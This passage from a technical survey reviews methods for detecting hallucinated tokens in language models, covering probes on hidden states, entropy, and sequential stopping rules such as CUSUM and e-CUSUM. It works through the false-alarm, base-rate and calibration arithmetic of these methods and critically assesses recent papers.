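Reading the model's internal state after a token is chosen, rather than one step earlier, adds information about whether that token is wrong. Suppose that after "born in" the model gives "Warsaw", the correct answer, a probability of 60% and "Paris" 40%, and the program draws one at random. The state at "in" is the same whichever city is drawn, so the best error score a detector can compute from it is 0.4, the overall chance of an error. If every choice in a text had these odds, correct and wrong tokens would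 all score 0.4, and the AUROC would be 0.5. A detector that reads the state at the chosen city can tell the two apart. This limit on the earlier state disappears if the program always picks the most probable token, because the earlier state then determines the choice.

The delay can be longer than one step for a phrase of several tokens. In "born in 2002", the probe may give a high score only at "02", after a program that shows each token immediately has already displayed "born in 20".

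Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, argue that their signal comes earlier, before the model outputs the token. They had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model answer questions about Wikipedia passages, including questions that the passages don't answer. At each of up to 96 steps, they saved the state that the model then used to choose the next token, so each state does precede its token.

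In their experiments, however, all five classifiers take the states from every step of a finished answer and return one verdict. The labels also apply to the whole answer. Most of these states come after the model has written part of the answer. On 5,000 new answers, the best classifier reached an AUROC of 0.858, while a simple network that averages all the states reached 0.744. The team also padded short answers with zeros up to 96 steps, so a classifier may have learned something from the length of the answer, which is unknown until generation ends.

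Salehmohamed and colleagues say these results directly support detection during generation, but they acknowledge that they did not test how early a token-level signal could trigger an intervention. One test would be to give the classifier only the first k states and measure how the AUROC changes as k grows.

### Signals before the answer begins

The earliest signals appear while the model processes the question. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used SAEs to find features that indicate whether a model recognises an entity, such as an athlete or a film. If a question names a footballer who doesn't exist, such a feature can indicate, before the model writes its first token, that it has nothing to recall about him.

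Changing these features also alters whether the chat version of the model refuses to answer, even though the team trained the SAEs on the base version. The features disrupt the attention heads that normally carry facts about an entity to the position where the answer begins. Most features that predict errors have weaker causal evidence. However, a model that recognises an entity may still get a particular fact about it wrong, such as Marie Curie's birth year.

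*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* compares hidden states before and after the answer. It adds a few trainable vectors to the model's input, alongside the token vectors, and trains them together with a linear classifier while the model's own weights stay fixed. With five added vectors and a hidden state of 4,096 entries, training adjusts about 25,000 parameters.

The tests used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters on trivia (TriviaQA), grade-school maths (GSM8K) and medical questions (MedQA). For the 32-billion-parameter model on trivia, using states from after the answer, the extended method with the extra vectors had an AUROC of 0.868 and an ordinary linear probe had 0.755. The extended method using states from before the answer still did better than the ordinary probe using states from after it in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

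That comparison shows that much of the error signal is present before the first token. It doesn't show that waiting for the answer is useless, because it changes both the method and when the score is taken. For the maths problems, the model writes its solution step by step, so a score taken before the first step predicts whether the model will fail rather than detecting a mistake it has already made.

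Such forecasts can fail. On the medical questions, even the probes that used the smallest model's finished answer had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.52, about the level of chance. The model may mostly have been guessing, in which case its hidden states would contain little information about which guesses were right.

Like adapters, the inserted vectors change the hidden states that the model uses to write, so the model must run a second time to leave the text unaffected. Checking before the answer starts requires only one more pass over the prompt.

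### Signals at the choice of a token

Token entropy is available just before the program chooses the next token. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, examined how well it detects false tokens at different positions within a false span. They used the human-marked spans in RAGTruth answers from three Llama 2 models and one Mistral model, which range from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

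For the first token of a hallucinated span, entropy had an AUROC close to 0.8. For later tokens in the span, it was only slightly above 0.5. For example, when the model starts an invented name, it could continue in many ways, so entropy is high. Once it has written "Robert Haver", the ending "ford" may be almost certain, just as it would be in a real name. The median span had six to eight tokens, so a system that relies on entropy typically gets a useful signal only at the first of them.

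The figure of 0.8 may be too high, because Snel and Oh compare the first hallucinated tokens with all correct tokens, including words like "the" and the endings of words. A correct name also begins where the text could continue in many ways, so a stricter comparison would use only the first tokens of correct names and dates. When Obeso and colleagues compared false entities with correct ones, entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.71 to 0.74 on long answers. The result for first tokens also varied considerably between responses.

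Snel and Oh measured only signals from the logits. They suggest that hidden states may show an even larger difference between first and later tokens, but this is untested. A trained probe could behave differently, since the last token of "born in 2002" is the most informative.

Just before a model makes a wrong choice, its hidden states may also contain evidence for the right answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) tested this on eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The questions came from PopQA, which covers facts such as where a person was born or who wrote a book. For each question where the model preferred a wrong first token, they checked whether the middle layers favoured the correct first token over those of up to eight other answers of the same type.

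They did this in three ways:

| Method of reading the middle layers | Wrong choices where the correct token came out ahead |
|---|---|
| The model's own output matrix | 23–42% |
| The output matrix after a correction for each layer | 33–43% |
| A trained probe | 27–31% |
| A control probe trained on random labels | 10–15% |

Picking one of nine candidates at random would be correct 11% of the time, so the evidence is real, but the methods often disagreed about individual questions. All three agreed on the correct token in only 10–16% of the failures.

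None of this yields an error detector on its own. To check whether the correct token is ahead, one has to know which token is correct. The same applies to an experiment in which Ruscio and Thompson edited the final hidden state. They increased its component in the direction of the correct token to the median level for successful answers:

h′ = h + (T − u·h)·u

Here u is the direction of the correct token, scaled to length 1, and T is the target level. The edit put the correct token first in 83–92% of failures, while a random shift of the same size did so in at most 0.6%. The complete answer was correct after the edit in only 30–38% of failures, because the model still had to write the rest.

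Failures were harder to repair when the middle layers already favoured the correct answer. Ruscio and Thompson paired these failures with others that started from a similar gap in the logits. The edit repaired the first group 7 to 16 percentage points less often, although the difference was statistically clear in only five of the eight models. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The original normalised the final hidden state twice, which distorted several results.

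### Signals after the token is in the text

Once the answer is in the text, the error signal is strongest at the words that contain it. If the model answers a question about the capital of South Carolina with "It is Columbia, a centre of government and education", the exact answer is "Columbia". *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) probes the token before the exact answer, the answer's first and last tokens, and the token after it. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes at the exact answer tokens detected errors better than probes at any other position.

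However, the study found these positions only after the answer was finished, by giving the question and answer to a separate algorithm that extracted the words that answer the question. During generation, a system doesn't know in advance which token will be the important one. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* suggests training a small model to recognise it. Obeso and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring every token, but they then have to keep the scores of the unimportant tokens low.

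Reasoning models write a long chain of steps before their final answer, which leaves more time for a warning. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) built Gnosis, a detector with about 5 million parameters that predicts whether the answer is correct. It uses the final-layer hidden states of all tokens so far and the attention patterns of all layers, both compressed to a fixed size. They trained Gnosis only on complete responses.

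On competition maths, Gnosis had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97 with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters and 0.85 with gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A probe that uses only the state of the final answer token scored 0.86 on the smallest Qwen3 model, where Gnosis scored 0.95. Gnosis therefore seems to benefit from using the whole solution. With only the first 40% of each response, its accuracy on maths and trivia was close to its best.

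A system could use this to save compute by abandoning solutions that are likely to fail. But it's weaker evidence that errors can be caught as they happen, because Gnosis predicts whether the final answer will be wrong, not where the mistake is or whether the model has made one yet. It's also impossible to identify the 40% point with certainty during generation, since the total length is still unknown. With responses of up to 12,000 tokens, that point can come as late as 4,800 tokens in.

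Part of the early signal may also come from the problem itself, because *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* predicts failures on maths problems before the first step. Comparing Gnosis at 40% with a good forecast from the question alone would help test this. Qwen3 and gpt-oss-20B date from 2025, so it is unclear whether the results hold for the larger reasoning models of 2026.

### Knowledge or difficulty

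A detector may predict errors because the hidden states reflect what the model knows, or because some kinds of question are harder than others. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) argue in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* that published results for predictions made before the answer mix these two effects. On ParaRel, a dataset of factual questions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered nearly everything correctly in some subject areas and nearly everything incorrectly in others, so a classifier that only recognised the subject would predict errors well.

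The form of a question can also help predict whether the answer is correct. A model that guesses is right about half the time on a question with two options, but almost never on an open question. Incomplete answer keys cause a similar problem. Daniel Bernoulli worked in more than one field, so if the key lists only physics, another correct answer is marked wrong. A classifier can then learn which kinds of question have incomplete keys.

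Seo and colleagues estimate the model's own contribution by subtraction:

contribution of the model's knowledge ≈ performance with all information − performance with information about the question only

If a predictor has an AUROC of 0.80 and a predictor that sees only the question has 0.72, only the difference of 0.08 would count as the model's contribution. One paper concludes that existing methods depend heavily on the question. The subtraction is only approximate, because information about the question overlaps with information about the model. A model that is weak in history will fail on history questions, so a classifier that recognises the subject has also learned something about the model.

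Tests on new datasets support the concern about shortcuts. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* uses three datasets, covering trivia, medical questions and maths. It trains detectors for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on two of them and tests on the third. The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.55 on trivia, 0.51 on medical questions and 0.57 on maths, and the version with extra input vectors had 0.63, 0.53 and 0.52. All six scores are far below those of detectors trained and tested on the same dataset. The datasets also differ in answer format and in the kinds of error they produce, so the low scores do not prove that the detectors learned only the topic.

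The best evidence that the signal doesn't track only question difficulty comes from Ruscio and Thompson. For each of their eight models, they found 18 to 45 cases where the model answered a question correctly with one prompt format and incorrectly with another. They copied the hidden state entering the last quarter of the layers from the successful prompt into the failing one. The model then chose the correct first token in 56–89% of cases, compared with 0–12% when the copied state came from a different question. The topic and the fact are the same in both prompts, so the late hidden states must contain information about whether this particular attempt will succeed, though a trained probe may not use it.

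Luo and colleagues studied what information probes use once the answer is in the text. They trained probes on 12 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, including two Qwen3 reasoning models, and then blocked attention from later tokens to the key words of the question. If the probe's prediction changed, they called the signal question-anchored, and otherwise answer-anchored. Sorting the cases this way guarantees some difference between the two groups, so a separate test is more informative. When the team gave the model only the answer, without the question, the probe's output stayed nearly the same for answer-anchored cases.

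For answer-anchored answers, the probe evidently responds to something in the answer itself, such as an implausible combination of names or a style typical of invented details. These answers more often involved obscure entities and were less often correct than question-anchored answers. Luo and colleagues conclude that the signal depends on the link between question and answer when the model has the relevant knowledge, and on patterns in the answer when it doesn't.

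The difference in accuracy could also come from how the team defined the question-anchored group. If blocking the question usually pushes the probe towards "wrong", the verdict will change mainly for answers that the probe had classified as correct. If the probe is reasonably accurate, most of these answers really are correct, so the question-anchored group would be more accurate.

### Transfer to new lengths, writers and tasks

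Obeso and colleagues tested whether their probes still work on text that differs from the training data. The results help narrow down what the probes detect, but each result has more than one explanation.

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a linear probe trained on long answers had an AUROC on trivia less than 0.05 below that of a probe trained on trivia. When tested on long answers, the trivia-trained probe was about 0.10 below the one trained on long answers. More trivia examples narrowed this gap but didn't close it.

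Detectors trained on long answers perform only slightly worse on short ones, which suggests that errors in both kinds of text share a signal. The drop is larger in the other direction, so good results on trivia don't show that a detector will work on long text. The larger drop may be due to the structure of the answers, since a trivia answer has one labelled entity in a predictable place, while a long answer has dozens, with true and false details close together. It may also be due to the difference in topics.

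Obeso and colleagues also had each of their five models read answers written by the other models. Probes with adapters typically lost only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC compared with the model's own text. The reading model didn't write these answers, so the probe can't depend only on traces of the model's own uncertainty while writing. The probe may detect a conflict between the text and what the reading model has learned. This would fit the findings that larger models were better detectors and that every detector did better on text from smaller models, whose mistakes a larger model is more likely to detect. However, the larger detectors also had more trainable adapter weights, which may explain part of their advantage.

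Surface cues would also transfer between models. All five models answered the same test questions, and Claude labelled all the answers. If both real errors and mistaken labels are more common on obscure topics, a probe that detects obscurity will work on every model's text. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* also finds that a detector can work on other models' answers and that the largest detector is usually the best. However, each detector generally does best on text from its own model. That small advantage may come from the part of the signal that depends on how the text was produced.

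Most surprisingly, the probes transferred to MATH, a collection of competition problems, even though they had been trained on names, dates and similar entities. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the linear probe distinguished correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC of 0.86, and the version with adapters reached 0.88, compared with 0.69 for token entropy and 0.79 for semantic entropy. The probes therefore can't depend only on obscure names. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the linear probe scored 0.845, slightly below semantic entropy at 0.852.

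The MATH test scores each solution by its highest-scoring token, but it doesn't show that the mistake is at that token. Length could also raise the score, and hard problems tend to need longer solutions. A baseline that counts tokens would show how much of the result length explains.

### Confident errors and recall

If hidden states reflected only uncertainty, a probe would miss the model's confident errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) shows that models can give wrong answers with high certainty even when they have the correct knowledge, and that these errors are consistent across models and datasets.

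Studies differ on what they count as a confident error. *HACK* (2025) uses the term "certainty misalignment" only for cases where the model has the correct knowledge, and separates them from cases where it is certain because it lacks the right information. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a broader category, defining a delusion as a false answer with an estimated belief score above a threshold. A learned misconception would count, even if the model had never learned the correct fact. The paper reports that delusions persist even when the model is given evidence against them.

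The multiple-choice experiments of Nourbakhsh and colleagues showed that internal features contain some information about confident errors. But their average result may combine errors that are easy to detect with others that are almost impossible to detect.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, regardless of whether it is true. In the paper's example, a model completes both "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The first answer is acceptable and the second is false, but both come from the same strong association between Obama and Chicago. An invented birthplace for an unknown person doesn't come from such an association.

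To separate these kinds of error, the team gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model 12,293 factual prompts, blocked attention to the subject's name, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise.

| | Correct answers | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
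| Number of prompts | 3,506 | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| Share for the least-known subjects | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Share for the best-known subjects | 52% | 14% | 34% |
| AUROC of existing detection methods | – | 0.48–0.69 | 0.86–0.93 |

The same difference appeared when the model was trained to refuse instead of making errors, while keeping its correct answers. It learned to refuse on 82% of unassociated errors but only 33% of associated ones.

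By definition, associated errors depend on the subject's name, as correct answers do, so some internal resemblance is inevitable. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the attention results. They also directly changed the hidden states of the subject and the last prompt token, and found that these states influenced correct answers and associated errors in similar ways. The definition alone doesn't explain the poor detection results, because a detector could have found some other difference between the two groups.

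A detector can have a good overall AUROC despite this weakness. Suppose its AUROC is 0.60 on associated errors and 0.90 on the others. Associated errors make up 16% of all errors here, so the overall AUROC is 0.16 × 0.60 + 0.84 × 0.90 = 0.85. Associated errors make up 29% of errors about the best-known subjects, and the same calculation gives 0.81. People often ask about well-known subjects, so a test set full of obscure ones would overstate the detector's performance in ordinary use.

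A probe that reads the model's state at the answer tokens might do better. Before the answer, the state at "born in the city of" may contain little more than the strong link between Obama and Chicago. Once "Chicago" is in the text, the model could in principle compare it with other facts it has learned, such as Obama's birth in Honolulu. Obeso and colleagues don't separate associated errors from unassociated ones, so we can't tell from their AUROC of 0.90 how many associated errors like "Chicago" a token probe would catch.

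## How token scores become a decision to stop

A probe scores each token, but a system also needs a rule for when the scores justify an interruption. The rule affects which errors the system catches. Even with a good probe, the system can raise many false alarms, because it checks each response many times and most of what it checks is correct.

### Combining the scores

Let s₁ … sₜ be the scores of the tokens so far. A gate can raise an alarm when one of these quantities reaches a threshold:

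- Highest score: max(s₁, …, sₜ)
- Mean: (s₁ + … + sₜ) / t
- Moving average: the mean of the last w scores
- Cumulative sum (CUSUM): Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + sₜ − k), with C₀ = 0

The constant k lies between the typical scores of correct and wrong tokens. A score above k raises the sum and a score below k lowers it, but never below zero.

Suppose an answer has 100 tokens and each correct token scores 0.05. In one version, token 50 completes a birth year incorrectly and scores 0.90. In another, tokens 50 to 59 form an invented claim and score 0.40 each. The table shows the mean at the end of the answer and the peak of each other quantity, with w = 10 and k = 0.2.

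| Rule | No error | One token at 0.90 | Ten tokens at 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Moving average | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 0.70 | 2.00 |

A threshold of 0.7 on the highest score catches the wrong year but misses the invented claim. A threshold of 0.3 on the moving average does the opposite. A threshold of 0.5 on the CUSUM catches both errors, detecting the invented claim at its third token, but three consecutive correct tokens scoring 0.40 would also trigger it. The mean barely changes with either error, and changes even less in a longer answer, so it's better suited to judging whether an answer is poor throughout.

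The CUSUM needs a floor at zero to keep correct text from offsetting a later error. Without the floor, the first 49 tokens would lower the sum to −7.35, and the invented claim would raise it only to −5.35.

The best rule also depends on how the probe learned to score. Obeso and colleagues' probe learns to give one high score per false span, which suits the highest-score rule. But a stray high score on an ordinary word can also trigger that rule.

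*Selective Risk Certification for LLM Outputs via Information-Lift Statistics* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2025) distinguishes token-gated methods, where any one token can cause the system to reject the response, from sequence-gated methods, which compute one score after the response is finished. Every baseline in the paper's list of adapted methods is sequence-gated. The entropy baseline, for example, uses the mean over all tokens. The experiments therefore don't show which kind of gate works better.

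### False alarms accumulate

Suppose a gate has a false positive rate of 10% per span. If a response contains 20 correct spans and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88.

The gate would wrongly interrupt 88% of such responses. To interrupt only 10% of them, it needs a false positive rate of about 0.5% per span (1 − 0.9^(1/20)).

Checking every token makes the limit on false alarms even stricter. The responses in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) are about 120 tokens long. At that length, keeping false alarms to 1% of correct responses would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.01% per token. Statisticians call this the multiple-testing problem. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) use ideas from that field to build a hallucination detector in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple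 Testing*.

Correlation between spans usually reduces the number of responses with a false alarm. If the 20 spans formed five independent groups of four, and the spans within each group always received the same verdict, the probability of a false alarm would be 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%. If all 20 always received the same verdict, it would be 10%. In Itkin's experiments, the scores of neighbouring correct tokens have a correlation of 0.94, and the correlation time is about 22 tokens, so 120 tokens amount to roughly five or six independent checks.

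However, correlation can concentrate the false alarms on certain users. Suppose a third of all responses are about obscure topics and have a false positive rate of 28% per span, while the rest have a rate of 1%. The average is still 10%. With 20 correct spans each, about 45% of all responses contain a false alarm, including nearly every response about an obscure topic.

If each of 20 spans has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm is at most 20 × 0.5% = 10%, however the spans are correlated. If they are strongly correlated, a threshold set to this rate is stricter than needed to stay within 10%, and it misses errors that a looser one would catch.

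### Base rates and AUROC

Even a gate with a low false positive rate can be wrong about most of the spans it flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 spans are wrong, and the gate has a false positive rate of 10% and a recall of 72%, the recall that the best token detector reached on long answers. It flags 72 of the wrong spans and 90 of the 900 correct ones, so only 44% of its flags (72 of 162) are right.

| Share of spans that are wrong | Correct flags per 1,000 spans | False flags per 1,000 spans | Share of flags that are right |
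|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 216 | 70 | 76% |
| 10% | 72 | 90 | 44% |
| 1% | 7 | 99 | 7% |

The detector is the same in every row. As models make fewer mistakes, a larger share of its flags will be false, unless the detector improves too.

AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it can't reveal this problem. It also averages over all thresholds, while a gate uses only one. For illustration, suppose the scores of wrong and correct spans follow bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.90 then corresponds to a recall of 70% at a false positive rate of 10%, close to the measured 72%. At the 0.5% false positive rate needed for 20 spans, recall drops to about 23%. If 10% of spans are wrong, 83% of the flags are correct, but the gate misses more than three quarters of the errors. Another detector with the same AUROC could do better or worse at that threshold, so researchers should report recall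 at very low false positive rates.

### What calibration adds

A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of errors. For example, 80% of the tokens with a score of 0.8 should be wrong. A developer can then derive the threshold from costs. If a missed error costs m and a false alarm costs f, interrupting is worthwhile when

p · m > (1 − p) · f, or p > f / (f + m).

If a missed error is four times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.2.

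Many detectors aren't calibrated because their training gives errors extra weight. A weight of w multiplies the odds of an error by w, so a score s corresponds to a true probability of

p = s / (s + w(1 − s)).

For Itkin's signal-fusion detector, w is about 17. If the detector fits its training data well, a score of 0.5 means an error probability of about 6%, and a score of 0.9 means 35%.

A score that is calibrated over all tokens can still be miscalibrated at the tokens where a gate stops, because the gate stops at the first high score. Suppose 100 tokens score 0.8 and 80 of them are wrong, so the scores are calibrated. If the wrong tokens come in eight runs of ten and the 20 correct tokens stand alone, the gate raises one alarm for each run and one for each correct token. Only eight of these 28 alarms (29%) are right. Calibration for a gate should therefore use the tokens where the gate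 would stop.

Calibration also doesn't make a weak score more informative. Itkin shows mathematically that rescaling a score doesn't change the trade-off between false alarms and detection speed. Fitting a flexible rising curve to the scores raised the information rate, which determines detection speed, by only 12%.

### How late the alarm comes

Itkin also measures how many tokens pass between the start of the first hallucination in a response and the alarm. His detectors use the 33 text measurements from his earlier work but process each response only forwards. The test contains 2,700 RAGTruth responses, 943 of which contain a hallucination. Each detector has a threshold that allows one false alarm per 100 correct tokens on average.

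| Detector | Responses caught | Average delay when caught |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on single tokens | 31% | 30.8 tokens |
| Boosted decision trees on single tokens | 40% | 17.9 tokens |
| Recurrent network, threshold on each score | 30% | 13.4 tokens |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 24% | 11.5 tokens |

The CUSUM has the shortest delay on the hallucinations it catches, but it catches the fewest, perhaps only the easy ones. When Itkin counts each miss as a delay until the end of the response, the average delay is 56 to 66 tokens. He attributes about two thirds of the gain over logistic regression to better scores for single tokens, and only 4.5 tokens to adding the scores up.

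These are poor results for a gate. A hallucinated span averages about 11 tokens, so even the fastest alarm typically comes as the span is ending. The false alarm rate is also high. If false alarms occurred at random at a rate of one per 100 correct tokens, about 70% of correct 120-token responses would contain at least one.

In theory, detection could be much faster. The minimum delay is approximately ln(100) / D, where D is the average evidence per token. Itkin estimates D at 3.5, which gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens, but his learned score captures only 0.78 per token. He suggests internal features as one way to get a clearer signal but doesn't test them.

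### The e-CUSUM monitor

In *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) built a gate that checks whether a model is stuck, rather than whether a particular fact is wrong. They tested it on 100 grade-school maths problems with 16-bit and 4-bit versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. The 4-bit version needs less memory but tends to reason worse.

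At each token, the monitor computes an alarm score:

aₜ = min(1, 0.7·rₜ + 0.3·uₜ)

Here rₜ measures how much of the recent text consists of repeated phrases, and uₜ measures how far entropy has risen above its recent level. The monitor then adds up the evidence:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log(1 + λ(aₜ − μ₀)))

The baseline μ₀ is the level of aₜ in healthy text, and λ sets how much each token counts. For a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is log(1/0.05), or about 3.0.

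The result depends heavily on μ₀. The team first set it to 0.15, although aₜ averaged 0.23 in correct, completed solutions. With λ = 0.5, for example, a token at 0.23 adds about 0.04 to the score, so ordinary text would trigger the alarm after roughly 77 tokens. In the team's tests, the monitor raised an alarm on 93–95% of all solutions. The team then raised μ₀ to 0.41, the 90th percentile of aₜ in the healthy solutions. With this setting, a token at 0.23 subtracts 0.09, while a loop with aₜ = 0.7 adds 0.14 per token and triggers the alarm after 23 tokens.

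With the new baseline, the monitor caught 46% of the failing solutions from the 4-bit model, and 61% of its alarms were right, compared with a base rate of 38%. For the 16-bit model, it caught 56%, and 57% of its alarms were right. It still raised false alarms on about 20% of the good solutions, four times the nominal rate. Ettifouri and colleagues note that they didn't strictly separate the calibration data from the test data.

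When the alarm goes off, the system deletes a fixed number of recent tokens and continues with different sampling settings. After repeated alarms, it also inserts "Wait, let me re-check the previous step." A limit on the number of interventions prevents endless retries.

Accuracy rose from 63% to 69% for the 4-bit model and from 68% to 72% for the 16-bit model. With only 100 problems, both gains could be due to chance (p = 0.18 and p = 0.48). The system also generated 28% more tokens, and the study doesn't compare it with other ways of using the extra tokens. The accuracy results probably come from the uncalibrated monitor, since Ettifouri and colleagues blame its indiscriminate alarms for the correct answers that the intervention made wrong. They tested the new baseline by rescoring saved solutions, so its effect on accuracy is unknown.

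### The case against log-probability

Ettifouri and colleagues considered a simpler monitor that adds up the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens after subtracting their expected value:

Dₜ = log p(chosen token) + Hₜ

Hₜ is the entropy before the choice. If the model gives "Warsaw" 60% and "Paris" 40%, Hₜ is 0.67, and Dₜ is +0.16 for "Warsaw" and −0.24 for "Paris". The average over the model's own choices is 0.6 × 0.16 − 0.4 × 0.24 = 0. This average is zero for any probabilities, whether or not the model is right. In a confident loop, the chosen token has a probability close to 1, so both terms are close to zero and the monitor isn't triggered.

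On synthetic token sequences, the log-probability monitor flagged 63% of the healthy sequences but only 42% of the confident loops. The e-CUSUM flagged every loop and no healthy sequences. The team presents this as a check of the mechanism, since they built the loops around the repetition that their monitor measures.

The argument is convincing for confident errors but doesn't rule out log-probability in general. In the example above, Dₜ is lower for the wrong city. Perplexity, which doesn't subtract the expected value, also distinguished false entities from correct ones better than chance in the tests by Obeso and colleagues. The e-CUSUM can also miss confident errors. If the normalised uₜ can't exceed 1, entropy alone contributes at most 0.3, which is below the baseline of 0.41. The calibrated monitor then can't raise an alarm without repetition, so it would miss a confident, fluent error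 such as "born in 1876".

The methods of Akter and Ettifouri and their colleagues use output probabilities and text rather than internal features. A good detector of this kind may work nearly as well as one that also uses hidden states. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), Li, Ma and Wang combined the available output information into a strong baseline and then added hidden states, which raised AUROC by only about 0.004 for open-ended answers and 0.039 for multiple-choice questions. The large advantage of probes in other studies may be partly due to weak baselines, such as entropy alone.

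### A stopping rule that uses hidden states

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, use hidden states to decide when to abandon a solution. At each token, a small two-layer network estimates V(t), the probability that the final answer will be correct. They train it on finished solutions, labeling every token by whether the final answer was correct, which avoids compute-heavy sampling at each position.

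The system stops when the estimate falls below r, the value of abstaining. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and passing the problem to a person 0.3, the system should continue only while the chance of success is at least 30%. With an abstention rate of α and an accuracy of S on the remaining answers, the average reward is

α · r + (1 − α) · S.

If V were exact, repeated checks would do no harm. V accounts for all the text so far, so fewer than 30% of the solutions stopped at r = 0.3 would have ended correctly, however often the system checked. But an estimate of V has random errors, and the lowest of hundreds of estimates will often be too low. The proofs that this rule works better than never abstaining assume an exact V.

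In practice, it still did better than the other methods tested. On OlympiadBench, a set of difficult maths problems, the Phi-3 model alone got 16% right. When the system abstained on 90% of the problems, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the baselines. For Qwen 2.5, which got 43% right alone, the figures were 91% and 75%. Abstaining this often also discards many correct answers. Out of 1,000 problems, Phi-3 alone would solve about 160, but the system would deliver only 64 of those.

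Stopping partway also makes coverage harder to measure. *LEMON* (2026), which describes a monitor that reads attention maps, defines token-coverage as the average share of each response's tokens that reaches the user. If a system delivers one of two 100-token responses in full and cuts the other off after 60 tokens, coverage is 50% but token-coverage is 80%. The selective risk counts only the delivered tokens, although a user may have little use for 60% of an answer.

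### Which guarantees are available

A threshold that worked on past responses may fail on new ones. Statistical guarantees limit this risk only if their assumptions hold, which is less certain once the gate starts changing the text.

Conformal prediction can limit false alarms without assuming that tokens are independent. Suppose a developer collects 99 correct responses, records the highest token score in each, and uses the 90th smallest of these values as the threshold. If a new correct response comes from the same source, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The probability that any token in the new response exceeds the threshold is therefore at most 10%, however many tokens it contains.

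The method requires exchangeability, meaning the order of the responses carries no information. Akter and colleagues argue that autoregressive text violates this assumption. The tokens within a response do violate it, but here each complete response counts as one item. The more practical danger is that users may ask about different topics from those in the calibration data. The gate could also satisfy the guarantee without catching any errors. According to Akter and colleagues, other conformal methods for text produce a set of possible answers with a guarantee for the set. Such a guarantee doesn't directly determine when a system should stop writing one answer.

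The limit on false alarms is guaranteed only for the gate's first alarm. Until then, the text is the same as it would have been without the gate. After a rollback, the model writes new text from a point where its previous attempt looked suspicious, and the calibration responses contain no such text.

Anytime-valid tests allow a check after every token. The e-CUSUM monitor derives from one that multiplies the factors 1 + λ(aₜ − μ₀) without a floor. The product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets at every token that the alarm score will exceed μ₀. If the expected score, given everything written so far, never exceeds μ₀, the bets are never favourable. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20.

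This guarantee can hold after a rollback only if the new text also meets the condition at every token. Ettifouri and colleagues chose μ₀ from pooled scores, which doesn't establish the condition even without a rollback. For example, a correct but repetitive calculation may keep the expected score above 0.41 for a while. The floor at zero also breaks the guarantee, because it resets the gambler's money to 1 whenever it falls below 1. In a long enough text, a false alarm then becomes almost certain. Ettifouri and colleagues therefore report measured false alarms instead of claiming the 5% limit, and suggest newer tests that restart in a statistically valid way.

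Akter and colleagues also derive an anytime-valid bound, for a quantity they call lift:

lift = log P(token) − log S(token)

The lift compares P, the language model's probability, with S, the probability from a simpler reference model. The system answers if the average lift is high enough. On eight datasets, it answered 77.0% of the questions on average at a target error rate of 2%, compared with 67.0% for the best baseline. But the bound only limits how far the measured average lift can be from its true mean, and doesn't limit how often answers with a high lift are wrong. It also assumes that the lifts are independent, although tokens in a text depend on each other. Akter and colleagues write that the method catches dangerous errors because the reference model gives them a low probability, which makes their lift low. This explanation is doubtful, because by their own formula a lower S makes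 the lift higher.

An older method offers a better model for a gate that changes the text. Schuster and colleagues published Confident Adaptive Language Modeling in 2022 to make generation faster. Their system skips the remaining layers for a token when a confidence score is high enough, and some versions compute this score from hidden states. Skipping layers can change a token and therefore everything after it. To account for this, the researchers ran the complete system on calibration prompts and chose a threshold for which

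P(average difference from the full model's output ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − ε.

The probability in the guarantee is over the random choice of calibration prompts, which must come from the same source as later prompts. Calibration includes the text as changed by the system's decisions, so the guarantee covers the effects of those decisions. However, it measures agreement with the full model, so an output that repeats the full model's false statement counts as a success.

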